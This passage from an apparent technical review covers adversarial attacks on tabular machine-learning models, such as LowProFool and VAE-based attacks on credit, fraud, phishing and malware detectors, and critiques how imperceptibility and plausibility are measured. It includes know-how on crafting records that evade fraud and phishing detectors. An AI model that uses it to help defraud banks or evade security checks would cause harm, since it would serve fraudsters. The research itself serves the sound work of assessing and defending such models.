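The custom norm cut the number of checked fields that the Boundary attack changed per application from 7.2 to 2.6, a fall of 64 percent. For the other two attacks, the fall was 16 percent. With the ban in place, ZOO changed only 4 percent fewer checked fields than with the standard norm. The slides that Cartella and colleagues presented with the paper overstate this reduction by showing the final count of 153 next to the 16 percent fall from the previous step.

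The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of norm. ZOO with the standard norm changed fewer checked fields than Boundary with the custom norm. HopSkipJump changed fewer checked fields after the ban than before it, even though the ban only reduced its options. It must have missed better solutions before the ban, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance in the search.

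Counting changes to checked fields is a fairer test than computing the norm that the attack minimised, but it still relies on the researchers' own list of ten fields and ignores the size of each change. One of ZOO's adversarial examples altered only the status of the applicant's checking account and lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues call such examples highly imperceptible. In the dataset's coding, the status changed from a small positive balance to no checking account. A loan officer might well look into that, and the bank could easily disprove it if the account was its own.

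The last test used a real fraud-detection system, which the researchers do not identify for security reasons. They created 44 altered fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and automatically accepted 6, or 13.6 percent. The attack can therefore carry over to a deployed model the attacker has not seen. Because the six accepted transactions bypassed the human check, the test doesn't show that the custom norm deceives operators.

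### Telling the expert where to look

A bank could direct the expert's attention rather than leave it as a fixed habit that attackers can exploit. Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018) suggested this in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, a year before LowProFool, an attack that three of them later worked on.

Their example is an insurer that uses a model to decide who can get credit insurance. The insurer can't know whether an applicant will default, so it has no correct answer to compare with the model's. But it can find out which features could most easily have changed the decision and ask for proof of those. If income is the only one, proof of income is enough.

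The method looks for the places nearest to the application where the decision would change. It draws 1,000 random records that receive the opposite decision and connects each to the application by a straight line. It queries the model at 100 points along each line to find where the decision switches. It then generates more records around those switching points, labels them with the model, and trains a small decision tree on them. The features the tree relies on most are the ones to check.

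Renard and colleagues illustrate this with one case from German Credit. An applicant gives an age of 46 instead of 47, and the model switches from rejection to approval. The method gives the credit amount an importance of 0.43, credit history 0.28 and age 0.10. They say the expert would check age first, because it is the first feature on the list that an applicant could easily manipulate. Age ranks third by importance, so the expert needs to know what applicants can lie about as well as what influences the model. They describe the work as preliminary, and no reviewer tested the list.

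If banks showed loan officers which features most influenced the model's decision on each application, LowProFool's weights could become badly outdated. The attack targets features that influence the model but have low weights, and the officers' attention could be drawn to those same features. An officer who learned that the number of pets could decide an application would start asking about pets. The weights would then need to depend on the individual record and on what the bank shows its staff.

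### The same importance, opposite weights

Other researchers use feature importance in the opposite way. For Ballet and colleagues, an important feature is one that the attacker should avoid changing. For Erdemir and colleagues, it is one where a defender should expect larger changes. They train models on adversarial examples, a defence known as *adversarial training*, and generate the examples within the limit

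$$\|\Omega r\|_p \leq \varepsilon,$$

where Ω is a matrix. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, this is a weighted norm, and feature $i$ on its own can change by up to $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$. One version sets each weight in proportion to $1/|\rho_i|$, where $\rho_i$ is the feature's correlation with the label. LowProFool's weights are proportional to $|\rho_i|$ itself. If salary has a correlation of 0.4 and pets 0.1, LowProFool's norm permits a change in pets four times as large as the change in salary, while this norm permits a change in salary four times as large as the change in pets.

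The two methods serve different purposes, so neither choice is a mistake. But "weighted by importance" doesn't specify a measure unless its author says whether important features should be harder or easier to change.

Erdemir and colleagues also measure importance with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features. A third version uses a full matrix based on the correlations between features, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. This distance would, for instance, penalise raising the loan amount while shortening the repayment period, because the two tend to rise together in German Credit.

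They tested these defences on 155 adversarial examples LowProFool generated from risky German Credit applications. The table shows the share each model still classified as risky, for two average perturbation sizes used in training. Without adversarial training, the share was 60 percent.

| Limit used in training | Size 0.3 | Size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L2 norm | 66.4% | 70.6% |
| Weighted by correlation | 68.0% | 71.3% |
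| Weighted by Shapley values | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| Mahalanobis, all applicants | 67.1% | 71.0% |
| Mahalanobis, good applicants only | 69.0% | 71.0% |

The weighted versions did slightly better each time, but one percentage point is only about one and a half applications. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered applications from 69.7 percent to about 65 percent at the larger size, while approving everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time on this dataset. Erdemir and colleagues were surprised that correlation weights were not more clearly the best defence, since LowProFool uses correlations too. This may be because their training makes the largest changes to highly correlated features, whereas LowProFool tends to change weakly correlated ones.

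Some attacks also target the important features directly. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (Gressel, 2021) ranks features by importance and pushes the highest-ranked ones towards typical values for the class the attacker wants. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time on average across four phishing datasets and one financial dataset. *Boundary on the Table* uses Shapley-based rankings to concentrate changes on the features to which the model is most sensitive, and its success rates often exceed 95 percent.

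Phishing also shows that a feature can be important to a detector without being noticeable to people. Gressel built working phishing pages that looked identical to the originals but had different values in features the detector relied on. The attack then succeeded only 13 percent of the time on average, but the intended victims would not notice the changes, because they see the page and not the values the detector computes from it.

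Weights can also be based on how far each feature can move without changing the model's decision. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) computes a separate limit for each feature and proves that the decision stays the same within those limits. For one image of a handwritten digit and an adversarially trained model, the best equal limit for all pixels was 0.057, while the separate limits had a geometric mean of 0.146. Some pixels could change much more than others without affecting the decision. These limits help a defender see where a model is fragile, but they don't measure what a person checking the input would notice.

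Finally, weights can reflect what attackers are able to change. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an attack by Teuffenbach and colleagues on network-intrusion detectors. It resembles LowProFool but weights each feature by how hard it is to modify. Erdemir and colleagues tried a stricter version of this idea on malware, where the attacks add bytes to a program without affecting what it does and so can change only three groups of features. They trained one model on perturbations to those groups alone, which gave it the advantage of training designed for this kind of attack. At the largest perturbation size, it caught 95.8 percent of the altered malware, compared with 89.7 percent for the model trained with correlation weights and 88.4 percent for the one trained with the ordinary norm.

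## Can plausibility be measured statistically?

Statistical measures of plausibility are based on the idea that an altered record should look like records that really occur. A bank can compare a new loan application with thousands of past ones without knowing anything about the loan officer, whereas a feature weight depends on somebody's judgement about what the officer reads.

### Seven properties

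He and colleagues divide imperceptibility into seven properties and give formulas for four of them. In the table, $r$ is the perturbation, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$, and $V$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.

| Property | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | length of the perturbation | $\lVert r \rVert_p$ |
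| Sparsity | number of changed features | $\lVert r \rVert_0$ |
| Deviation | length of the perturbation, allowing for correlations | $\sqrt{r^\top V^{-1} r}$ |
| Sensitivity | numerical changes relative to each feature's usual spread | $\sum_i \lvert r_i \rvert / \sigma_i$ |

The other three are immutability (features such as race do not change), feasibility (every value stays within a realistic range) and feature interdependency (related features, such as age and age group, stay consistent). These have no formula, and He et al. judged them by reading individual altered records with some knowledge of the subject.

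To assess feasibility, they compared records from Diabetes, a table of medical measurements, with clinical reference ranges. The model classified one 23-year-old with a glucose reading of 74 and a body mass index of 29.7 as not diabetic. LowProFool changed that classification by raising glucose to 199 and the index to 67.1. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed it with a glucose of 137 and an index of 46.

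He et al. call the index of 67.1 unrealistic, but a simple range check would probably accept it. LowProFool gave a second patient exactly the same two values, 199 and 67.1, which suggests that these are the upper limits of their columns. Such limits normally come from the data, so some real patient probably had an index of 67.1.

All four formulas start from $r$, so a bank that holds only the altered application can't compute any of them.

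### The Mahalanobis distance

The formula for deviation is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a bank standardises loan amount and repayment period, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a change of $a$ in the amount and $b$ in the period has the length

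$$d = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 1.8ab + b^2}{0.19}}.$$

Raising both the amount and the period by one standard deviation, the move (1, 1), gives a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{0.2/0.19}$, or about 1.03. Raising the amount and shortening the period, the move (1, −1), gives $\sqrt{3.8/0.19}$, or about 4.47. The L2 norm is 1.41 for both moves. The Mahalanobis distance also stays the same if the bank switches from dollars to thousands of dollars, or from standardisation to min-max scaling, because $V$ changes along with the columns.

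To judge whether an altered record is plausible, an evaluator should measure its distance from the mean of the data, not from the original record. Suppose an applicant wants an unusually small loan over an unusually long period, at (−1, 1). The move (1, −1) takes the application to (0, 0), the average for both features. The perturbation has a length of 4.47, yet the altered record is very ordinary.

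That version has a standard cut-off. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several features), the squared distance from the mean follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 95 percent of genuine records lie within a distance of 2.45, so an application at (1, 1) passes and one at (1, −1) is an outlier.

Real tables often don't have that shape. If weekly working hours cluster around 20 and 40, then 30 hours may be at the mean and still be rare. One-hot encoding causes worse problems. The columns for one categorical feature add up to 1, so $V$ has no inverse, and the evaluator has to drop a column or use a substitute for the inverse. Rare categories also get very large distances. If one applicant in 10,000 borrows for a wedding, that column has a standard deviation of 0.01, and every wedding loan lies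 at least 100 units from the mean. The 95 percent cut-off for a table with 105 columns after encoding is about 11.4, so the test would flag every wedding loan, including those nobody had altered.

### What an 85 percent success rate means

He and colleagues applied the four formulas to attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (another linear classifier) and a small neural network. They used the five datasets described earlier and five attacks. FGSM and PGD have a fixed budget, while DeepFool, LowProFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for a short perturbation without one. LowProFool ran only on the two datasets without categories. The table shows part of the results. PGD scored almost the same as FGSM.

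| Target | Attack | Success | L2 | Sensitivity | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | FGSM | 84.7% | 0.57 | 2.50 | 3.7 |
| | DeepFool | 84.5% | 0.96 | 2.67 | 4.7 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 45.2% | 0.19 | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | FGSM | 75.0% | 0.78 | 1.69 | 7.4 |
| | DeepFool | 78.1% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| | LowProFool | 75.8% | 0.75 | 1.35 | 7.4 |
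| | Carlini and Wagner | 75.0% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 8.0 |

An 85 percent success rate on Adult probably means that the attack flipped nearly every prediction, not that 15 percent of records resisted it. He and colleagues count a success whenever the model's answer for the altered record differs from the true label, even if the model had already misclassified the original. The neural network classified 85.2 percent of the unaltered records correctly. With two classes, an attack that flips every prediction makes those 85.2 percent wrong and the other 14.8 percent right, so its success rate is 85.2 percent. Success rates are close to clean accuracy on the other datasets too, so FGSM and DeepFool were probably flipping nearly every prediction there as well.

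If success is counted the same way, an attack that changes nothing has a success rate equal to the model's error rate. Carlini and Wagner's attack had a success rate of 14.8 percent on Adult records against the support vector machine, which has an error rate of 14.7 percent. The attack's perturbations had an average length of 0.0006. He et al. sensibly excluded this combination because its success rate was below their 30 percent minimum.

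They conclude that success and imperceptibility trade off against each other. No attack ranked first on both, and for the three attacks without a budget, successful examples had generally moved further than unsuccessful ones. The comparison of distances is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an attack flips nearly every prediction, its "unsuccessful" examples are mostly records that the model originally got wrong and the attack corrected. Models tend to be less confident on records they get wrong, so a smaller perturbation will flip them. The gap could therefore appear even if keeping perturbations small did not reduce the attacker's success.

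On Adult, Carlini and Wagner's attack made much smaller changes than FGSM, but its success rate was 40 percentage points lower. On Diabetes, it matched FGSM's success rate with a perturbation a quarter as long.

The published deviation scores don't help here because they don't fit the formula. For FGSM against the neural network on Adult, sensitivity averages 2.50 over four numerical features, so the largest change in a record must average at least 0.62 standard deviations. A Mahalanobis distance can't be smaller than the largest such change, but the published average distance is 0.08. At most, the scores can be used to rank the attacks, and Carlini and Wagner's mostly ranks best.

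### TabAttackBench

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger experiment in *TabAttackBench*, using eleven datasets, three of which had categorical features. They attacked logistic regression, a neural network and two transformers, networks that learn how features relate to one another. They dropped LowProFool, added BIM (essentially PGD without its random starting point) and included random noise as a baseline. To compare imperceptibility, they gave FGSM, BIM and PGD an L∞ budget of 0.3 on min-max scaled data.

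The benchmark reports an *outlier rate*, the share of altered records that fall beyond a chi-squared cut-off, instead of an average deviation. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity (market prices) | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The attacks that minimise L2 length produced far fewer outliers on these tables, with exceptions. On Breast Cancer, even DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack had outlier rates of 67 to 93 percent. On phoneme, a table of speech sounds with five features, BIM's rate was 100 percent against logistic regression but only 11 percent against one of the transformers.

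Two inconsistencies make the exact rates hard to interpret. In the journal version, He and colleagues define an outlier by its distance from the mean of the data, but their formula for the outlier rate uses the distance from the original record. The two distances can give opposite answers, as the loan at (−1, 1) showed. The perturbations also seem too long for the stated budget. The phoneme dataset has five features scaled from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 0.3 permits an L2 length of at most $0.3 \times \sqrt{5}$, or about 0.67. The benchmark lists an average of 1.27 for PGD against logistic regression on that dataset.

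PGD also changed about half of the one-hot columns, while FGSM and BIM left them almost untouched in the neural networks. He et al. argue that PGD's projection step helps it navigate categories. A simpler explanation is its random start, which shifts every zero slightly up or down. Clipping then returns the negative values to zero and leaves about half the columns slightly above it. These small values would be meaningless fractions rather than new categories.

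The benchmark then combines L2 length ($D$), the share of features changed ($S$), the outlier rate ($O$) and sensitivity ($N$) into one imperceptibility score, after bringing them to similar scales:

$$\text{score} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{D} + \frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{O} + \frac{1}{N}}.$$

This is a harmonic mean, which is pulled towards its lowest entry. Because low values are good here, one very good measure can offset three very bad ones. An attack with values of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.04, much better than the 0.1 of an attack with 0.1 on all four. He and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a deficiency in any one measure would noticeably affect the total, but it has the opposite effect.

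He and colleagues set their thresholds using a random-noise baseline. An attack counts as effective if its success rate exceeds 65.9 percent, the highest that noise achieved, and as imperceptible if its score, a blend of four distances, is below 0.181, the lowest that noise achieved. DeepFool mostly met both conditions. FGSM, BIM and PGD were effective but perceptible. Results for Carlini and Wagner's attack fell into two groups, both imperceptible but only one effective.

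### Staying on the manifold

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data form a single elliptical cluster. If they don't, a neural network can learn their shape. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a record. Training pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, so that a small change to a code should produce another realistic record. Researchers call the set of realistic records the data *manifold*.

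The attack works on the code and never edits the record directly:

1. Encode the original record as a latent code $z$.
2. Add a small change $\delta$ to the code, and decode $z + \delta$ into a complete record.
3. Give that record to the classifier, and adjust $\delta$ to push the classifier away from the correct class while keeping $\|\delta\|_2^2$ small.
4. Repeat for up to 300 rounds, then decode the final code.

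The decoder picks one value for each categorical feature, so the result has no fractional categories, and it has learned which values go together.

The researchers tested this on six datasets and three kinds of model. They flagged a record as an outlier if the Mahalanobis distance between its latent code and the average code was too large. They defined an *in-distribution success rate* as the success rate multiplied by the share of records that were not outliers. The results below are for attacks on an ordinary neural network, with an L∞ budget of 0.5 for FGSM.

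| Dataset | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | FGSM: in-distribution success | VAE: success | VAE: outliers | VAE: in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 94.6% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
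| Pendigits (pen strokes) | 77.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

On Phishing and Covertype, the difference is very large. On Adult, the VAE attack flips about half as many decisions as FGSM but gets twice as many past the outlier test. The VAE attack fails on German Credit, the dataset closest to the loan example.

The test favours the VAE attack, however. It measures distance in the latent space of the same autoencoder that generated the records, where the attack's penalty already keeps codes near their starting points. A bank's filter would use some other model, and records that are ordinary under this autoencoder might be outliers under the bank's. The printed rule also compares the plain distance with the chi-squared value, when it should compare the squared distance. For Adult, which has 16-number codes,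 the printed rule puts the cut-off distance at 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the software follows that rule, the test is very lenient.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of non-outliers is also a shortcut. The product equals the share of records that both succeed and pass the outlier check only if success and outlier status are independent. With 50 percent success and 50 percent outliers, the product is 25 percent, but the true share could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Counting the records that meet both conditions would give the true share.

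German Credit has only 1,000 records, too few to train a good autoencoder. When the VAE encoded and decoded those records without an attack, it returned the right category 74 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, only about 4 percent of applications would come back with all eleven categorical features intact. This is a serious defect for an applicant, because the altered application may be plausible but describe a different person, with changes that do nothing to win approval.

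Staying on the manifold also conflicts with sparsity. On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of the 12 features. Adding a penalty on the total size of the changes cut the success rate from 51 to 29 percent but still left 4.6 features changed. This makes sense when features are correlated. An applicant who overstates income also has to adjust the debt-to-income ratio, so the most plausible false application often changes more features than the minimum.

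### Likelihood and causes

A more general way to express plausibility is *likelihood*, which is how probable a record is under a model of the data. The Mahalanobis distance is a special case. If the model is a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$, then

$$\log p(x') = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(x' - \mu)^\top V^{-1}(x' - \mu),$$

so the records with the smallest distance from the mean have the highest likelihood. A richer model can accommodate clusters, categories and curved relationships.

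Likelihood still doesn't show which feature depends on which. The correlation between age and years in employment is symmetric, but growing older makes a longer career possible, not the other way round. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds this asymmetry into an attack called LCSA. The attack learns several *structural causal models*, which compute each feature from the features that influence it. When LCSA changes one feature, the change spreads to all the features that depend on it. The attack assumes full access to the target model.

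LCSA beat the best earlier attacks in 45 of 50 test configurations, and its records evaded anomaly detectors that catch those earlier attacks. The detector test is better than the VAE's in that the detectors are separate from the generator. The paper also argues that standard attacks can produce records that are statistically likely but semantically inconsistent, which is a criticism of purely statistical measures.

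The meaning of the downstream changes that a causal model predicts depends on what the attacker does. If an applicant pays off a credit card, the share of credit in use falls automatically, as the model predicts. If the applicant only lies about income, nothing else actually changes, and the predicted changes are the other lies needed to keep the application consistent.

### Gower distance and AURORA

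All these methods estimate something from the whole table, and German Credit shows how that can fail when the table is small. Another approach is to keep a plain distance but treat numbers and categories separately. He and colleagues suggest Gower's distance, from 1971, as an alternative worth exploring, though they didn't test it. Its usual form averages one term per original feature:

$$d_G(x, x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j.$$

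For a numerical feature, $d_j$ is the absolute change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the value is unchanged and 1 if it changes.

For the applicant who overstated income by 0.03 of its range, lowered the debt-to-income ratio by 0.04 and relabelled the car loan, the Gower distance over these three features is (0.03 + 0.04 + 1)/3, or 0.36. Without the relabelling it is 0.02. Gower's distance counts a switched category once, where one-hot encoding counts it twice, but the switch still outweighs the other two changes. The distance ignores correlations, and because it divides each numeric change by the feature's range, one very rich customer still shrinks everybody else's income changes. It also compares only two records, so on its own it measures similarity to the original. An evaluator could use it to measure plausibility by finding the distance from the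 altered record to the nearest real one.

Silva and colleagues built a related distance into AURORA, their open-source tool for testing models on tabular data. AURORA adds the Euclidean (L2) distance over scaled numerical features to the Hamming distance over encoded categories, which is the number of positions that differ. A switch from one category to another therefore adds 2. The tool regards a perturbation as plausible up to the threshold

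$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \lvert \text{median}(X_j) \rvert,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Past the threshold, AURORA adds a penalty to the distance for each invalid category value. It then gives the altered record a weight that depends on $x$, the amount by which the distance exceeds $T$. With the last line simplified, the weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9x/T & \text{if } 0 < x \le T \\ \dfrac{T}{20(x - T/2)} & \text{if } x > T. \end{cases}$$

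A record at twice the threshold counts for a tenth of a success, and the weight shrinks towards zero beyond that.

Silva and colleagues tested AURORA on attacks against 1,000 records in a network-intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The detector was 99.7 percent accurate and used two numerical and two categorical features (the connection's protocol and state). The unmodified black-box attack HopSkipJump changed 81.8 percent of the detector's answers, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Its typical distance was 147, far above the threshold of 4.03, so AURORA reduced its score from 81.8 percent to 0.12 percent. A version that restored valid categories after the attack changed 42.9 percent of the answers at a typical distance of 4.0, which was within the threshold, so AURORA did not reduce its score.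 A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, changed 89.2 percent.

AURORA summarizes the results as a robustness score from 0 to 100. With the attacks suited to tables, the detector scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. With the original attacks, it scored 83 and 73. Silva and colleagues warn that a user who tests a model with unsuitable attacks may wrongly conclude that it is robust. The score of 73 is also flawed because AURORA doesn't adjust one of its three equal components, the loss of accuracy, for distance. That component accounts for nearly all of the 27 points lost, so the impossible records still affect the score.

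The threshold allows large changes to a record. With two categories, $2C$ is 4, so the numerical features contribute only 0.03 of the 4.03. If those features are scaled from 0 to 1, changing both across their full ranges adds at most 1.41 to the distance. An attacker could also switch one category and stay under the threshold at 3.41. A valid record can exceed it only by switching both categories. Invalid records can also avoid the penalty, which applies only to records over the threshold. A connection state of (0.9, 0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0) differs in two positions and would get full weight.

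The threshold depends on how the data are scaled because it uses medians. Suppose incomes run from $0 to $200,000, with a median of $50,000, a mean of $60,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. Min-max scaling puts the median at 0.25, which allows a change of $50,000. Standardisation puts it at −0.33, and 0.33 standard deviations is $10,000. The same column therefore adds five times as large an allowance in dollars under min-max scaling as under standardisation. If the column were perfectly symmetric, standardisation would make its median zero, and the column would add no allowance however widely incomes varied.

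Relabelling a column can change its contribution to the threshold even when the information stays the same. If the median customer uses 10 percent of the available credit, a column for "share of credit used" contributes 0.1, while a column for "share of credit unused" contributes 0.9. A median shows where the middle of a column lies relative to zero, but a tolerance for change should depend on how much the values vary. The standard deviation or the gap between two percentiles would be a better basis.

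### A copy of somebody else's application

The journal version of *TabAttackBench* illustrates a "minor yet realistic" perturbation with a record from German Credit. The attack raises the loan from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and the repayment period from 24 to 31.3 months, and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. Each value is well within the range of the data, but a loan officer might question a period of 31.3 months and would notice if the age didn't match the applicant's passport. None of these experiments tested altered records on loan officers or others who check such records professionally. They measured how closely the records resembled a dataset or, in the case of LCSA, whether they evaded particular anomaly detectors.

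Likelihood and Mahalanobis distance can measure how plausible an altered record looks, but not whether the applicant could make the changes or what that would take. The most plausible altered record is an exact copy of a real, approved application, because it lies at distance zero from a genuine record, respects every correlation and passes any filter that passes the original. To match it, however, the applicant might need a different job, a different age and another person's twenty-year credit history.

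## Which features can an attacker change?

A loan applicant can enter a false salary on a form but not a false credit history, because the bank gets that from a credit bureau. *Mutability* is whether, and in which direction, an attacker can change a feature. It determines much of the feasible set, the altered records an attacker could submit, before anyone measures the distance between the original and altered records.

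Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 accounted for mutability, 38 kept every value within a valid type and range, and 28 kept related features consistent. Only 13 did all three.

### Masks, limits and prices

The simplest way to specify which features an attacker can change is a *mask*, a row $m$ with a 1 for each feature they can change and a 0 for the rest. The attack multiplies every step by the mask, so the features marked 0 stay the same. All the one-hot columns of a categorical feature need the same entry.

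A mask cannot express a one-way change. For that, each feature's change needs a lower and an upper limit:

$$r_{\text{low}} \le r \le r_{\text{high}}$$

If both limits are zero, the feature cannot change. If only the lower limit is zero, the feature can rise but not fall. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses limits like these for software, where an attacker may be able to add some components but not remove them.

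Mutability can also be expressed as a cost. Kireev and colleagues assign a cost to each feasible change and exclude impossible ones from the feasible set. Giving impossible changes an infinite cost would have the same effect, because no budget would cover them. Treating mutability as a cost is useful because it shows that whether a feature is mutable can depend on the attacker's budget. Dyrmishi and colleagues, for example, count features that are "prohibitively costly" to manipulate as immutable, but a change that is too costly for a lone fraudster may be within a gang's budget.

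Suppose a fraudster wants to make a $2,000 card payment. The record contains an amount in whole dollars up to 5,000, one of three devices, one of four email domains and one of two card types. The table shows the number of possible records, including the original.

| What the fraudster can change | Possible records |
|---|---|
| Everything | 120,000 |
| Everything except the card type | 60,000 |
| The same, but the card's limit is $2,000 | 24,000 |
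| The same, but another card with that limit costs $20 | 24,000 with a budget below $20, otherwise 48,000 |

### Why researchers freeze a feature

Some features describe facts that cannot change. Baviskar, for example, lists date of birth as immutable but says an attacker can manipulate self-reported income.

Attackers can't change some features. A borrower can't edit the score that a credit bureau sends to the bank, and Gressel notes that a phishing site can't use Google's domain name because Google already owns it.

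A third reason is that the change would defeat the attacker's purpose. A fraudster could probably get a $1 payment accepted but would gain almost nothing from it. Gressel's phishing attack only added elements to the pages, because removing some could have stopped the pages from working. Often a change would only partly defeat the purpose, since a fraudster who wanted $2,000 still gains from taking $1,000. Dyrmishi and colleagues found five studies that changed only features with little effect on function, and warn that this restriction may weaken the attack.

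Finally, a researcher may think that a feature *should not* be changed. He et al. call a feature immutable if it can't change or if "ethical or practical considerations" forbid changing it. They argue that changing gender, age or ethnic group to influence a loan approval would be biased, so attacks should not be allowed to do it.

That may be a good rule for a bank, but it doesn't determine what an attacker can change. If the form asks for the applicant's sex and the answer affects the decision, a dishonest applicant can tick the other box. An evaluator who freezes the feature on ethical grounds will miss this attack and overestimate the model's robustness. They will also miss evidence that the model discriminates, which is presumably an ethical concern for them too.

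### Changing a fact and misreporting it

An applicant can write a false date of birth on a form, but whether the lie works depends on what the bank checks. Two studies of the German Credit data described earlier made opposite assumptions about age. Cartella and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't change it, which suits a bank that checks passports. Renard and colleagues considered it easy to manipulate, which suits a bank that accepts the form without checking.

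| Feature | Changing the fact | Misreporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Impossible | Easy, unless the bank checks a passport |
| Income | Takes a better-paid job | Easy, unless the bank asks for payslips |
| Credit card balance | Takes money to pay it down | Impossible if a credit bureau reports it |
| Purpose of the loan | Means borrowing for something else | Easy, and hard for the bank to check |

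A single mask can be ambiguous for a feature like credit card balance. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their attacker change it, but a mask that freezes all credit bureau data would not. A borrower can pay down the balance before applying but can't simply type in a lower one.

The permitted directions also depend on whether a person actually changes a feature or only misreports it. *ElliCE* (2026) concerns *recourse*, advice to rejected applicants about what they could change to be approved. It gives two examples of one-way features, education that cannot decrease and debt that cannot increase. A person can't lose a degree but can dishonestly leave it off the form. Debt can increase, so that rule only makes sense as a limit on what to advise.

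*Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) uses a softer one-way rule. It marks each feature with +1 if it should not increase, −1 if it should not decrease and 0 if either is fine. People can still change a feature in the wrong direction, but the classifier's designer is penalized for rewarding the change. This is reasonable if the goal is to give people good incentives. An evaluator who copied these markings into an attack would assume that the attacker obeys them.

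### Actions and columns

Attackers act on objects such as web pages, apps and payments, and the defender's software computes a row of numbers, the features, from each object. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the *problem space* and the set of rows the *feature space*. A *feature mapping* $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features, $x = \varphi(z)$. This mapping usually cannot be inverted, so an attacker who knows which features would fool the classifier may not know how to build an object that has them.

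Suppose the attacker wants the perturbation $r$ and applies a series of changes $T$ to the object. The result is usually

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + r + \eta,$$

where η contains the *side effects*, the changes in features that the attacker did not want but could not avoid. To add a function to an app, for example, an attacker may also have to add the code it depends on. Side effects can help or hurt the attack.

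Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted perturbation in feature space fools the classifier, no real object will either. This result depends on the limits placed on the features, and limits that are too tight can hide a real attack. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that if a permitted perturbation does fool the classifier, an attacker who knows how to produce every permitted perturbation exactly can always build a real object that fools it too. Without that knowledge, a real attack may still be possible but is not certain, so a successful attack in feature space does not prove that anyone could carry it out.

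They also attacked a malware detector using real Android apps. They transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, and removed nothing so that the malicious part would keep working. The attack produced thousands of apps that evaded the detector, and each took a few minutes to generate on average.

Gressel's phishing experiment shows how much the problem space can matter. The detectors used 52 features of a page's address and code. Gressel restricted the attack to code features that needed to increase and that a program could increase repeatedly without changing the page's appearance. The amount of text met these conditions, but the attack made some pages gigabytes in size, so Gressel dropped that feature, leaving eight. After altering each page, Gressel recomputed all its features to include the side effects.

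| Detector | Success in feature space | Success with real pages |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 1.4% |
| Neural network | 100% | 12.7% |
| Neural network for tables (fastai) | 100% | 21.1% |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 10.7% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 24.0% |

In feature space, small perturbations fooled logistic regression, but only very large ones fooled the decision tree. With real pages, logistic regression was the hardest to fool and the decision tree the easiest, so an evaluator choosing between them from the feature-space results would have picked the wrong one.

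But the eight features are only the ones Gressel could safely automate changes to, and a phisher can change more. Gressel says that attackers control nearly all of a page's code and address, and expects more careful engineering to greatly improve the attack. So the 1.4 percent is not a good estimate of what a determined phisher could achieve.

### One action, many columns

Changing a card payment changes other features too, because fraud detectors rely heavily on features that summarise a card's history. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) studied a payment network's data with about 250 such features. They let the attacker change only the payment itself, then updated the summary features to match, exactly where possible and with estimates elsewhere.

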